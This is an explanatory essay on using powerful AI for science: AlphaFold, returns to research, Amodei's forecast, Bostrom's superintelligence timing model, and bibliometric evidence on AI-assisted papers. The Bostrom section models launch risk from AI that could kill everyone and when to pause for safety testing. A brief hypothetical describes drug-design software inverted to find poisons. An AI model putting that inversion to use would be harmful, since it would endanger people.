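# Is faster science always a good use of powerful AI, and who decides what AI works on?

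## What does it mean to point powerful AI at science?

Powerful AI is AI that can do most intellectual work, including research, at least as well as skilled people. Its owners can use it for many kinds of work, such as writing software, selling advertising, planning military operations and looking for new medicines. Scientific research has fewer opponents than most of the alternatives, and people who disagree about almost everything else in AI often agree that science is its best use. This agreement matters because money, computers and researchers devoted to science are unavailable for other work, and because somebody has to decide which science they go to.

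Demis Hassabis is probably the best-known advocate of the idea. He co-founded DeepMind, the AI laboratory that Google later bought, and ran it until August 2026. That month, Pichai and Hassabis told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis would become chair of DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. In 2025 he told The Guardian that, given his way, he would have left AI in the lab for longer and "done more things like AlphaFold, maybe cured cancer or something like that." The interviewer Cleo Abram read the remark back to him in April 2026 on her series Huge Conversations.

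Hassabis stood by the remark and expanded on it, according to an unofficial transcript on the site Versolexis. In his ideal world, the best scientists would have worked together to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. Their project would have resembled CERN, the particle-physics laboratory run jointly by European states, and they would have made sure they understood each step before taking the next. He thought this might have taken a decade or two longer. In the meantime, they would have built narrow systems for particular scientific jobs, so that the public had cures, materials and energy sources without waiting for AGI.

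It went differently because language turned out to be easier for machines than even the optimists had expected, and because ChatGPT turned that discovery into a commercial race. Hassabis said this had benefits too: progress is faster, the public gets to use systems only three to six months behind those in the labs, and millions of users find faults that no in-house test would. His alternative, a patient, CERN-like project, would have needed every other capable lab to be patient too. He more or less conceded the underlying problem in a Stanford talk that McDowell (2026) published: the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma, where any lab that takes more time over safety gives an advantage to those that don't.

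### What AlphaFold did

A protein starts as a chain of amino acids and folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what it does in the body. For fifty years biologists had wanted to predict the shape from the chain alone. Hassabis and Manyika (2026), in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*, put the number of possible shapes for an average protein at roughly 10³⁰⁰, far too many to try one by one. Measuring a single protein's shape in a laboratory typically takes weeks to months, and scientists had mapped only about 200,000 proteins that way, according to Harvard Medicine (2024).

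Some earlier programs simulated the physics, which needed too much computation even for medium-sized proteins. Others inferred a protein's shape from its evolutionary relatives. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, the 2021 paper on the system's second version, describes the results of both approaches as far short of experimental accuracy. DeepMind instead trained a neural network on the roughly 150,000 structures that laboratories had already worked out. The network learned regularities linking a protein's chain to its shape, so it had to search only a tiny fraction of the possibilities.

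The evidence that this worked came from a blind test. Every two years, the organisers of a competition called CASP give entrants the amino-acid sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have determined but not yet released. On 96 such targets in 2020, AlphaFold 2 averaged 0.88 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. *Assessment of prediction methods for protein structures determined by NMR in CASP14* equates that score with an error of about 1.5 ångströms in the position of the protein's backbone, roughly the length of a bond between two carbon atoms.

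How DeepMind released its predictions mattered as much as their accuracy. The usual practice was to run a server where biologists submitted one protein at a time. In a 2021 meeting, Hassabis worked out on his phone how long it would take to predict the structures of all 200 million known proteins at ten seconds each. One machine would need about 63 years, so sixty-odd machines could finish in a year. DeepMind therefore predicted nearly all of them and put the results in a free public database. When Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) counted more than two million users in 190 countries. Fortune (2026) put the figure above three million by February 2026.

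Hassabis is careful not to treat AlphaFold's wide use as evidence of cures. When Abram told him that she had struggled to find a drug that AlphaFold had sped up and that a patient could take today, he answered that some drugs had reached clinical trials. His favourite example, the structure of the nuclear pore complex, was from basic biology. The complex is a huge ring of proteins that controls what passes in and out of the cell nucleus. The prediction problem is also narrower than its reputation suggests. John Moult, who co-founded CASP, said in 2020 that AlphaFold had "largely solved" it, but Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here's why scientists aren't alarmed* points out that this applies to one benchmark. Many proteins switch between shapes as they work, and researchers still struggle to predict those changes or how other molecules will bind.

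### From instruments to researchers

AlphaFold is a specialised scientific model, an AI system trained for one class of scientific problem. It predicts the shapes of biological molecules but cannot prove a theorem or plan an experiment. A general-purpose model, such as Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude, can be used for many tasks, from writing code to proving theorems.

*The Industrialization of Research* (Jeannot, 2026), an essay from the French computing institute Inria, distinguishes specialised AI systems from general-purpose models. With AlphaFold, people designed the network, chose the training objective and framed the problem, and the system worked very efficiently within those limits. A general-purpose model can take an open problem, try approaches, reformulate the question and reach a solution with little human guidance. Jeannot regards this as a difference of kind, because the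 specialised system speeds up what scientists do while the general one starts to do it.

Two mathematical results from the first half of 2026 show how far general-purpose AI had come. In February the computer scientist Donald Knuth described a problem in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging, that he had worked on for several weeks. Claude Opus 4.6 solved it in a few hours, over about thirty rounds of exploration. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved an eighty-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. Erdős had asked how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and guessed that the largest possible count grows only barely faster than the number of points. The model found a family of arrangements that exceed this limit, using tools from algebraic number theory that, according to Jeannot, nobody had thought to apply.

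Pointing powerful AI at science means giving AI systems a part in the whole cycle of forming hypotheses, designing experiments, reading the results and deciding what to try next. This goes well beyond building more tools like AlphaFold, and it is also the plan of the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission. DeepMind built AlphaFold as a scientific tool, and nobody can redirect it to writing advertisements. A general-purpose model can switch from research to other work, including research that most people would not want done, so its owners and users have to keep deciding whether to use it for science.

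The boundary between specialized and general-purpose AI is less clear in practice than in definition. At Stanford, Hassabis called AlphaFold a "specialized hybrid system" because it borrows many ideas from general-purpose work. His wish for many AlphaFolds first and AGI later assumes that specialized systems could have kept borrowing such ideas while general-purpose research stayed well short of AGI.

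### Three meanings of "unambiguously good"

At Stanford, Hassabis also said that AI's uses in health, medicine and science are "unequivocal goods like AlphaFold", and that there ought to be twenty AlphaFolds. In his August note to staff, he wrote that the "No.1 application of AI" should be improving human health. The two statements are compatible, but a person could accept either one and reject the other.

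Calling a use of AI unambiguously good may mean that it is good on average, with total benefits exceeding total harms, that it is good in every case, with no project leaving the world worse off, or that it is better than any other use of the same resources. The last claim depends on opportunity cost, which is the value of the best alternative use of those resources.

Hassabis described to Abram drug-design software that proposes a compound and predicts how strongly it will bind to the protein behind a disease. The software then checks the compound against the body's other 20,000 or so proteins, because a drug that binds to the wrong ones is toxic, and it alters the compound and repeats. Suppose a hundred teams use such a system. In this invented example, ninety-nine of them produce medicines worth one unit of benefit each. The hundredth reverses the toxicity check to search for poisons and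 does 20 units of damage. The net benefit is 79 units, so the software is good on average by a wide margin, but not in every case.

Suppose the same computers and chemists could have worked on malaria and leishmaniasis instead and produced 120 units. Then the software's actual use was worse than the alternative, even without the poisoner, since 99 is less than 120. The numbers are made up, but the pressures behind them are real. Hassabis calls AI a dual-purpose technology and lists misuse by individuals or states as one of his two main worries. He also told Abram that drug companies neglect diseases like malaria and leishmaniasis because there is little money in them.

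Even the modest claim that faster science is good on average can fail because of a single project. If the damage from the one bad project rose to 100 units, the total would be negative, even though ninety-nine teams out of a hundred did exactly what everyone hoped. Whether faster science is good therefore depends partly on how much weight we give to rare and very large harms.

Comparing science with other uses of AI is also difficult because the answer depends on whose alternatives count. When DeepMind gave its protein structures away, Google gave up revenue, and Scientific American notes reports of friction inside the company over a breakthrough that brought prestige but little direct income. Keeping the structures private would have hurt a parasitologist with no budget for structural biology. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' announcement says that predicting and designing proteins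 "confers the greatest benefit to humankind", borrowing the wording of Alfred Nobel's will. Read literally, this is a claim about every alternative and everybody affected. Someone dividing up a budget has to work out that comparison, though a prize committee does not.

### Speed, direction and where the choices fall

The speed of science is how quickly researchers get from a question to a reliable answer, and its direction is which questions they take up. Science can speed up without its direction improving. AlphaFold made one step of research, predicting protein structures, much faster, but DeepMind first had to choose protein folding over other problems in biology.

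Hassabis told Manyika, a senior Google executive, that DeepMind looks for problems with a huge space of possible answers, enough data (or a good enough simulator) to learn the structure of that space, and a clear quantity to maximise or minimise. Among these, it prefers what he calls root nodes, problems whose solution opens whole new branches of research. Moult says protein folding was attractive because DeepMind could show clearly whether it had succeeded. These are sensible rules for choosing a project, but they rule out diseases with few measurements and no agreed test of success, however many people have them.

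Faster science can also change what scientists work on, sometimes for the better. Most experimental work on protein structures had gone into human proteins, so the free database made the largest difference to people working on tropical diseases or on wheat and other crops. Groups that could never have paid for the laboratory work could start working on drugs right away.

In the two mathematical results of 2026, people still supplied the questions. Knuth had his problem before Claude saw it, and Erdős's conjecture dated from 1946. Hassabis told Manyika that asking the right question is the hardest part of science, and that AI systems did not yet have the creativity for it. If systems come to choose their own hypotheses, which is the goal of plans for automated research, then whoever trains and instructs them will influence choices that individual scientists used to make.

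Some of those choices come early, when a company decides what to train a model for and whom to assign to it. In the summer of 2026 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had broken up the AlphaFold team. The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic* quotes Pushmeet Kohli, who heads DeepMind's science programme, as saying that after nine years of pursuing one grand challenge after another, "the strategy has evolved." DeepMind now also builds systems on top of Gemini that assist scientists and may eventually automate parts of their work. Jumper, a Nobel laureate, had moved earlier in the year to a Google team trying to catch up with rivals in AI coding, and then left for Anthropic. Debora Marks of Harvard Medical School gave Scientific American a good defence of the break-up: the team had finished what it set out to do. That explains why the work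 on folding stopped, but not why coding came next.

Compute is the computing capacity used to train and run AI, and its owners must divide it among competing uses. A company needs it to train the next model and to serve paying customers. Its researchers also need it to test new ideas at a reasonable scale, because otherwise, as Hassabis explained in a podcast interview transcribed by Versolexis, those ideas may fail in the main system. He calculated on his phone that predicting the structures of the world's proteins would take few enough machines for a laboratory head to commit them during a meeting. By contrast, research that runs on the largest general-purpose models competes with every other use of those models, and only a few very large companies own enough compute to build them.

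Who can use the results is a separate decision. DeepMind let anyone use the AlphaFold 2 predictions. AlphaFold 3 also covers how proteins interact with potential drugs, but DeepMind released its trained weights only for academic research. Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug company, has 18 or 19 drug programmes and is building more advanced systems on the same line of work. The terms of release can therefore determine whether a discovery serves every biologist or mainly one company.

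Finally, an owner can bar certain uses altogether, but it is also free to lift the ban. When Hassabis joined Google, he obtained a pledge that DeepMind's AI would never serve military or weapons purposes. TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (April 2025) reported that the pledge was gone ten years later and that Google was selling AI services, including DeepMind's, to the United States and Israeli militaries. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported that Google agreed to a further deal with the Pentagon in April 2026, and that several employees said publicly that they had resigned over it.

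## What is the case for speeding up science?

American life expectancy at birth was 47.3 years in 1900, 69.7 in 1960 and 78.5 in 2018. Infant deaths fell from 100 in every 1,000 births in 1915 to fewer than six in 2017, and American income per person is about 25 times its 1820 level. *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (Jones and Summers, 2020) attributes much of this progress to science and technology. It cites a comparison by Kevin Murphy and Robert Topel. In 1900, 18% of American boys died before their first birthday. At 2005 death rates, it would take 62 years for 18% of a group of newborns to die.

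Some of these gains came from clean water and anti-smoking campaigns, but those campaigns depended on Pasteur's germ theory and decades of research into tobacco. David Cutler and colleagues, whose history of falling mortality Jones and Summers cite, reviewed the rival causes and concluded that no explanation makes sense without scientific knowledge at its centre. Valuing a life at $3 million in 1990 dollars, William Nordhaus estimated that longer lives had been worth more to Americans each year than all the measured growth in their consumption.

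### What a dollar of research returns

History shows that research as a whole has been worthwhile, but not how large the benefit has been. Economists try to estimate the social return, which is the benefit to everyone, including the investor, per unit of spending. This is hard to measure because much of the benefit goes to people other than the investor. Rivals copy an invention, customers gain more from it than they pay, and someone may build on it thirty years later. Economists also have to subtract losses, such as money spent on failed projects and the profits firms lose when rivals take their customers. Studies of single inventions tend to choose successful ones, so they can overstate the return on research as a whole.

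Jones and Summers avoid the problem by looking at the whole economy at once. Suppose the United States stopped all research for one year and then resumed exactly the same projects. It would save one year's research budget. Every later advance would arrive a year late, so income in each future year would be lower by one year's growth. Dividing the loss by the saving gives the return on a dollar:

return = (g / r) ÷ (x / y)

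Income per person grows by 1.8% a year. At a discount rate of 5%, which makes later benefits count for less, a permanent gain of that size is worth 36% of one year's income. The research and development that produces it costs 2.7% of national income, so a dollar of research returns about $13.30 (36 divided by 2.7).

The estimated return depends heavily on the discount rate, falling from $66.70 at 1% to $9.50 at 7%. It also assumes that all growth comes from research and that the benefits start immediately. With an average lag of six and a half years, the return falls to $9.60, and with a lag of twenty years, to $4.90. New ideas often need new machines too, and counting that investment as a cost lowers the return to between $4 and $5.30. Some improvements require no spending, because workers get better at their jobs. If half of all growth came that way, the lower figures would halve again.

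Other corrections raise the estimate, because official statistics undercount improvements in the quality of goods and barely count the value of longer lives. Including these can take the return above $20 per dollar spent. Jones and Summers use about $5 as a conservative estimate and find it difficult to get an average below $4.

The average return describes research that society already does, but speeding up science means doing more, and a second team may duplicate the work of the first. Jones and Summers therefore also estimate the return on an additional dollar, at $3.70 to $11.40 depending on how quickly returns diminish. In the most pessimistic case, doubling the research effort yields only 17% more innovation. These estimates start from the uncorrected $13.30. Combining the lowest one with the harshest correction for machines would leave the extra dollar roughly breaking even, before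 any allowance for health. That combination is probably too pessimistic, but the case for more research is still less one-sided than it looks from the $13.30 average alone.

The method also counts harms only after they reduce national income. A pathogen that nobody has released, for example, does not lower the estimated return on the research that made it possible. The economist Matt Clancy has built a model that weighs such risks against the gains. The estimated return is also an average across all research and development. In the United States, 62.5% of that spending goes to developing particular products and only 17% to basic research. A high average return does not show that any given use of AI in science is good, let alone the best available.

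### Amodei's compressed century

If research is this valuable at its present speed, a technology that multiplied the speed could be worth an enormous amount. The best-known forecast of this kind comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024) imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works alone on tasks lasting days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. He predicts that, if things go well, such AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into the first 5 to 10 years after it is built.

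The forecast depends on Amodei's belief that about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living systems, drives more than half of all progress in biology. Amodei, who used to work in the field, thinks more talent could raise the rate of these discoveries at least tenfold. The same few people tend to make them repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could have come earlier. For example, biologists knew about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, in the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. Many started as small projects that nobody thought promising. Since most do not depend on one another, many teams of AI systems could pursue them at once.

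Amodei doesn't think intelligence is enough by itself. He names several things that limit what it can do:

- The physical world is slow. Cells take days to grow, animal experiments take months and human studies can take decades.
- Good data are scarce, especially data that separate one biological effect from thousands of others.
- Living systems are so complex that even a very clever researcher struggles to predict what an intervention will do.
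- Human institutions add their own delays, including the rules and paperwork around clinical trials, though he thinks an effective drug could get from start to finish in about a year.
- Physical laws set limits that no amount of intelligence can change.

Because of these limits, he predicts a tenfold acceleration and not a hundredfold one. He is open to a thousand years of progress in a decade but very sceptical of a century's worth in one year, because some experiments have to follow others and each takes time. He expects the limits to loosen as AI finds ways around them, for example by replacing animal experiments with better cell models.

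Amodei calls his tenfold figure a guess. Its weakest support is probably the argument from missed opportunities. CRISPR looks like an obvious lead because someone followed it up, and there is no list of the bacterial curiosities that led nowhere. An AI system in 1990 would have had to pick the right curiosity or test a great many, and testing is slow. Amodei also runs a company that sells AI, and he acknowledges that such companies can sound like propagandists when they talk about its benefits. Still, the forecast is useful because it makes clear which assumptions matter. Someone who thinks experiments are the real constraint can accept everything he says about machine intelligence and still expect a much smaller acceleration.

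### What a year of delay costs

Suppose a disease kills one million people a year, and a cure would prevent 800,000 of those deaths once everyone who needed it could get it. If the cure arrives one year sooner, 800,000 fewer people die of the disease.

A slow rollout does not change this sum, as long as every stage of it happens a year earlier. Say the cure saves 200,000 people in its first year, 500,000 in its second and 800,000 in every year after that. Starting a year earlier saves an extra 200,000 people in the first year and an extra 300,000 in each of the next two, which again adds up to 800,000. The reasoning is the same as in Jones and Summers's year without research.

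Suppose AI saves a full year in the laboratory, but manufacturing then delays the drug by nine months. Patients get it three months sooner, and the gain falls to 200,000 lives. Similarly, if a cure needs four years of discovery followed by eight years of testing, manufacture and delivery, making discovery ten times faster cuts the total from 12 years to 8.4. That prevents 2.88 million deaths, a third of the 8.64 million that speeding up every stage tenfold would prevent. Even so, faster discovery alone would save a great many people who would otherwise die before the cure reached them.

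Advocates of speed sometimes apply this reasoning to all deaths at once. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) notes that 170,000 people die every day, or about 62 million a year. Delay would be responsible for all of these deaths only if AI would prevent every one of them as soon as it arrived. If faster science could prevent only 1% of them, a year's delay would result in about 620,000 more deaths.

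### Bostrom's timing model

Bostrom does make something close to the stronger assumption, and works out what follows. Many readers did not expect his paper to lean towards speed, because he is known partly for warning about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The paper is about superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, and most of the benefit he counts comes from cures for all diseases and treatments that reverse ageing.

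Bostrom compares developing AI to a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease. The surgery is risky, but without it the disease will eventually kill the patient. He thinks this comparison is better than Russian roulette, which critics of AI development often use.

He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, the average person alive today has about 40 years left. With it, he supposes, everyone would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, roughly 0.07% a year, which works out at an average of 1,400 more years. Let x be the probability that the launch kills everyone immediately. Launching raises life expectancy if

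(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds whenever x is below about 97%. If successful AI gave people only 60 years instead of 1,400, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. So the startling number comes almost entirely from the assumption about ageing. An AI that cured many diseases but left people to grow old would justify far less risk.

The general version allows for differences in the quality of life as well:

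x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

The yearly chance of dying is m₀ before superintelligence and m₁ after a successful launch, and quality of life is q₀ before and q₁ after. If the yearly chance of dying is constant, life expectancy is one divided by that chance, so a life expectancy of 40 years corresponds to a 2.5% chance of dying each year. If life after the launch were 60 years long and twice as good, the limit would rise from 33% to 67%.

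The result also depends on how much people care about the distant future. Bostrom's later models include a discount rate, and he treats 3% a year as a medium value. Putting that rate into his formula cuts the 97% limit to about 44%, because most of the 1,400 years are so far away that they hardly count.

**Waiting for safety.** A patient can also postpone surgery until the surgeons improve. In the next version of the model, safety research reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year, while people go on dying of ordinary causes. Bostrom's formula for the best waiting time is

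t* = (1/r) × ln[ p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

where p₀ is the risk today and r is the continuous rate at which it falls. (If the expression in the square brackets is 1 or less, the best time to launch is now.) The table gives the results for a starting risk of 50%, without discounting.

| Yearly fall in risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
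| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

The longest wait is justified when safety improves at a moderate rate. If it improves very slowly, waiting achieves little and people die in the meantime, and if it improves very fast, a short wait is enough to finish the work.

In the second row, the best time to launch under the model is when the chance of killing everyone has fallen to 19%. At that point, another year of research would lower the risk by only about two percentage points, and the ordinary deaths during that year would roughly cancel out the benefit. A higher starting risk makes the wait longer but does not change the 19% threshold.

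That stopping point is probably too high even on Bostrom's own terms. A constant 2.5% annual chance of death gives the right life expectancy but puts too many deaths in the early years, so the model overstates how many people would die during a short delay. In reality, 62 million people die each year, only about 0.75% of the world's population. Using that rate in the formula lowers the stopping point to about 6%, though it would rise again as today's population aged.

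**"Swift to harbor, slow to berth."** Safety research is unlikely to progress at a steady rate, so Bostrom splits the timeline into two phases. In the first, nobody has built the system yet, and researchers can only study weaker ones. In the second, the system exists but its developers have not deployed it widely. They can test it directly and use it to help with safety work. He expects this phase to bring a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, perhaps a year of fairly fast progress, and then diminishing returns.

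If that is right, time is most valuable just after the system becomes available. For many settings of the model, the best plan is to pause at that point for some months or a few years. For some settings, it is also worth hurrying through the first phase. Bostrom's slogan for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth."

He adds a version with safety tests, where the best plan is to let the launch date depend on the results instead of fixing it in advance. Developers launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. This helps only if the people in charge are willing to stop after a bad result.

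The slogan has two weak points. The first concerns the period before superintelligence. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models an AI lab deciding when to pause for a month of safety research. Pausing later can make the research more productive and more relevant to the final system, but it gives no protection against anything that goes wrong before the pause. If systems on the way to superintelligence are dangerous, hurrying through the first phase is less attractive than in Bostrom's model, where nearly all the danger from AI comes at launch.

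The other is that somebody has to be able to stop. Bostrom likes the idea of a leading developer using up its lead on extra precautions, but he says any lead is currently only a few months. Government-imposed pauses could last longer, but he lists many ways they could backfire, such as driving work into secret or military programmes. If a developer raced to build advanced AI and then found three rivals level with it, it would have taken on the risk without getting the pause meant to reduce it.

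The more that specialised scientific models or human researchers can do about ageing, the weaker the argument also becomes for hurrying towards anything more dangerous. Bostrom calculates that if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years without superintelligence, a 50-year wait for superintelligence would lead to fewer deaths than a ten-year wait does now.

### Whose lives count

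All of these results are based on a person-affecting view, which counts only effects on people who exist or will exist regardless of the choice. Bostrom narrows this to people alive today. The impersonal view counts the welfare of everyone who might ever live, including people whose existence depends on the choice.

Whether a delay is worthwhile can depend on whether we count future people, as an invented example shows. Suppose a ten-year delay leads to 620 million deaths that faster science would have prevented, which is every death in the decade, but lowers the risk of extinction by one percentage point. If we count only the eight billion people now alive, the lower risk saves an expected 80 million lives, far fewer than the delay loses. But if a hundred billion people would live in the future provided humanity survives, it saves another billion expected lives, and the delay is clearly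 worth it. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that the impersonal view could justify very long delays if they made extinction less likely.

Even people alive today have different interests in when the launch happens. The old and the sick have less time to wait, and the poor have less to lose, so Bostrom concludes that giving extra weight to the worst off favours an earlier launch. A healthy 20-year-old has good reason to prefer a later one.

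The model also leaves out most of what people want apart from longer and better lives. Bostrom considers that grandparents care about their grandchildren, but he thinks this roughly cancels out because the young care about their elders too. He does not count the wish for humanity to continue after everyone now alive is gone. The model also omits outcomes worse than death, such as permanent subjugation. And because it adds up expected years of life, it gives the same result for a 97% chance that everyone dies as for the certain death of 97% of people. Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk can be read either way, but I suspect few people would regard accepting the certain death of 97% of people as a medical decision.

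In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström finds Bostrom's paper reckless. He doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe in exchange for a thousand years of life, and he wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence. He calls Bostrom's statement that he is only exploring one perspective a "deniability clause".

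Bostrom replies that the analysis in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* does not by itself support any policy, because nobody controls the timing and attempts to change it have other effects. In the preface he wrote when he posted the paper online, he advises readers not to fixate on the numbers. He had planned to analyse the impersonal view as well, but left it out because of length and may never get to it.

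The reply is logically fair. Philosophers often work out what follows from a view without endorsing it, and many people do care mainly about those now living. Bostrom also states the restriction openly, naming the person-affecting stance in the abstract straight after the comparison with surgery. But people tend to repeat a slogan without its assumptions, so the 97% figure should never appear without them.

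Some advocates of speed defend focusing on the near term. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* argues that only short-term consequences are predictable enough to guide policy, so it is wrong to impose large, definite harms on living people for speculative benefits in the far future. This is a good objection to claims about how a delay would shape civilisation in a million years, but it is weaker against concerns about extinction, which could happen soon and would rule out later generations whatever they might have been like. The benefits of speed are also forecasts, since nobody has yet reversed ageing in people.

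## Does AI speed up discovery or only the output of papers?

AI can save lives if it leads to cures sooner. But most studies of AI in science measure things that are easier to count than discoveries, such as papers, citations or hours of work, and all of these can rise even when the number of discoveries doesn't.

### More papers on fewer topics

Much of the evidence comes from *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* by Hao, Xu and colleagues (Nature, 2026). The researchers studied 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 across six natural sciences, including biology, medicine and physics. They trained a language model to identify AI-assisted research from a paper's title and abstract, and its classifications mostly matched those of human experts. It flagged 310,957 papers, about 0.75% of the total. Scientists who used AI published roughly three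 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, received almost five times as many citations, and became project leaders 1.37 years sooner.

Some of this gap may exist because ambitious scientists in well-equipped groups try new tools first. The gap persisted when Hao and colleagues compared people whose early careers looked alike, but they acknowledge they can't fully establish cause and effect.

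They also found that AI papers cover a narrower range of topics. They represented each paper as a point in an abstract space where papers on similar subjects lie close together, then drew random batches of papers and measured the distance from each batch's centre to its furthest paper. The typical distance was 4.63% shorter for AI papers than for other papers. Papers that built on the same AI work also cited one another 22% less, which suggests that many groups build on the same popular result without paying much attention to each other's work. The amount of available data explained where scientists used AI, while a topic's popularity and funding did not.

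The 4.63% figure compares AI papers with other papers, and AI papers made up less than 1% of the total. Science as a whole becomes narrower only if AI work replaces broader work that people would otherwise have done. The distance to the furthest paper also depends heavily on outliers, although a separate measure of how evenly papers spread across topics gave a similar result. The most common AI methods in the data mostly predate ChatGPT, and the study excludes mathematics and computer science.

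AlphaFold had the opposite effect on what people studied. Biologists gained access to its predictions almost overnight in July 2021, so economists can compare research before and after. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) reports that basic research on proteins with no previously known structure grew by 15 to 40% relative to research on proteins that already had one. This fits with Hao and colleagues' observation that scientists use AI where there are data. A system that produces data on neglected subjects can therefore broaden research, while one that only analyses existing data will probably narrow it.

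### What language models have added

General-purpose language models have made papers much easier to write. Kusumegi and colleagues studied 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. They found increases in output of 23.7 to 89.3%, depending on the field and the researcher's background, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026), a review by Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues. Researchers who are not native English speakers were among those who gained most. Part of their increase may be real progress, because good work that was once hard to write up now gets published.

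The same study found that complex writing used to be a sign of better research, but among papers written with language models it is now a sign of weaker research. Journals now receive many manuscripts that are more elaborate but weaker in substance, so editors can no longer use polished prose as a rough guide to careful work.

Scientists report large benefits from AI. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT's FutureTech group. Respondents said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and that they put most of that time back into research. But 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years. The backlog of untested hypotheses had grown for 41% of respondents and shrunk for about 25%.

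Checking AI's work also uses up some of the time saved. Codreanu told Scientific American that 46% of those who save time spend more than a quarter of it on checking. Someone who saves seven hours and spends a quarter of them checking has a little over five left. The survey relies on people's own estimates, and Hall adds in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the respondents came from online panels, where frequent AI users may be over-represented.

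A longer list of hypotheses is useful only if the hypotheses are good. Codreanu told Gamble (2026) in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* that the study did not examine the quality of the hypotheses, though he suspects many are worth testing. About half the respondents said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, even though most thought it was making their field more ambitious.

AI companies' records show that scientists mostly use general-purpose models for the routine parts of research. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) covers 207,000 research sessions from August and September 2026. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that data analysis made up 33.7% of sessions in the ordinary version of Claude and generating ideas only 4.2%, although the scientists Anthropic surveyed considered ideas the most important part of discovery. OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier*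 (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) found that reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's research messages to ChatGPT. Almost all the scientists who answered OpenAI's survey expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, but as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) points out, this is a forecast and doesn't show that AI has done so.

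Good measurements of discovery itself are scarce, and one study that seemed to provide them is not reliable evidence that AI speeds it up. The study, a 2024 preprint by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then at MIT, reported large gains at an industrial materials laboratory. In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or the research, according to an editor's note in Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025).

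### The production-progress paradox

Scientific output was growing faster than discovery long before language models. In their July 2025 essay *Could AI slow science?*, Narayanan and Kapoor call this the production-progress paradox. The number of papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, but by the measures they review, progress stayed constant or slowed.

Progress is hard to measure, so the two Princeton computer scientists rely on several indirect signs. When Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen asked scientists to compare Nobel-winning discoveries from different decades, the later discoveries seemed about as important as the earlier ones, even though funding and staff had grown enormously. Matt Clancy found that about 90% of the prize-winning work in 1970 was less than 20 years old, compared with 50% in 2015. Economists have also found that it takes more and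 more researchers to sustain the same rate of improvement in computer chips, crop yields and life expectancy.

None of these signs is conclusive. Nobel committees may have a longer queue of discoveries to recognize, and the AlphaFold paper isn't "disruptive" by one popular measure. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the total pace of progress is less clear than its decline relative to the resources going in. Steady progress can still be worth its rising cost, as Jones and Summers's estimates suggest.

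Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation for the paradox is that publishing too many papers slows science down. When more papers come out than researchers can read, they rely on the ones everybody already cites, and an unfamiliar idea has little chance of being noticed. Universities also judge researchers by their number of publications, so a safe paper this year is better for a career than a risky project that may produce one paper in five years. If this is right, making papers easier to write makes the problem worse. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to adding lanes to a motorway when the delay is at a toll booth.

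They also expect more errors. Even before language models became common, scientists' mistakes in using machine learning had affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields. One review of over 400 papers on diagnosing COVID-19 with AI found that none had produced a clinically useful tool.

The mathematical results of 2026 are the best reply to this argument. Mathematicians had decided that Knuth's and Erdős's questions were worth answering before any AI system worked on them, so the answers are not just padding for a publication list. Jeannot, who worries a great deal about AI's effect on science, writes of such results that "This is not hype". Narayanan and Kapoor's essay appeared before these results, which show that AI produces more than papers.

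The results resolve only part of the paradox, because Narayanan and Kapoor were writing about science as a whole and allowed for exceptions in some fields. An AI system can solve a famous problem while thousands of people use similar systems to write unnecessary papers.

*Claude-shaped science* (2026) describes how the physicist Matthew Schwartz stopped trying to make Claude work on problems chosen in advance and let it look for ones that suited its abilities. Claude found connections between his calculations and ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. At first, many of these were technically correct but scientifically unremarkable, so Schwartz brought in specialists to steer the work towards questions that mattered in their fields.

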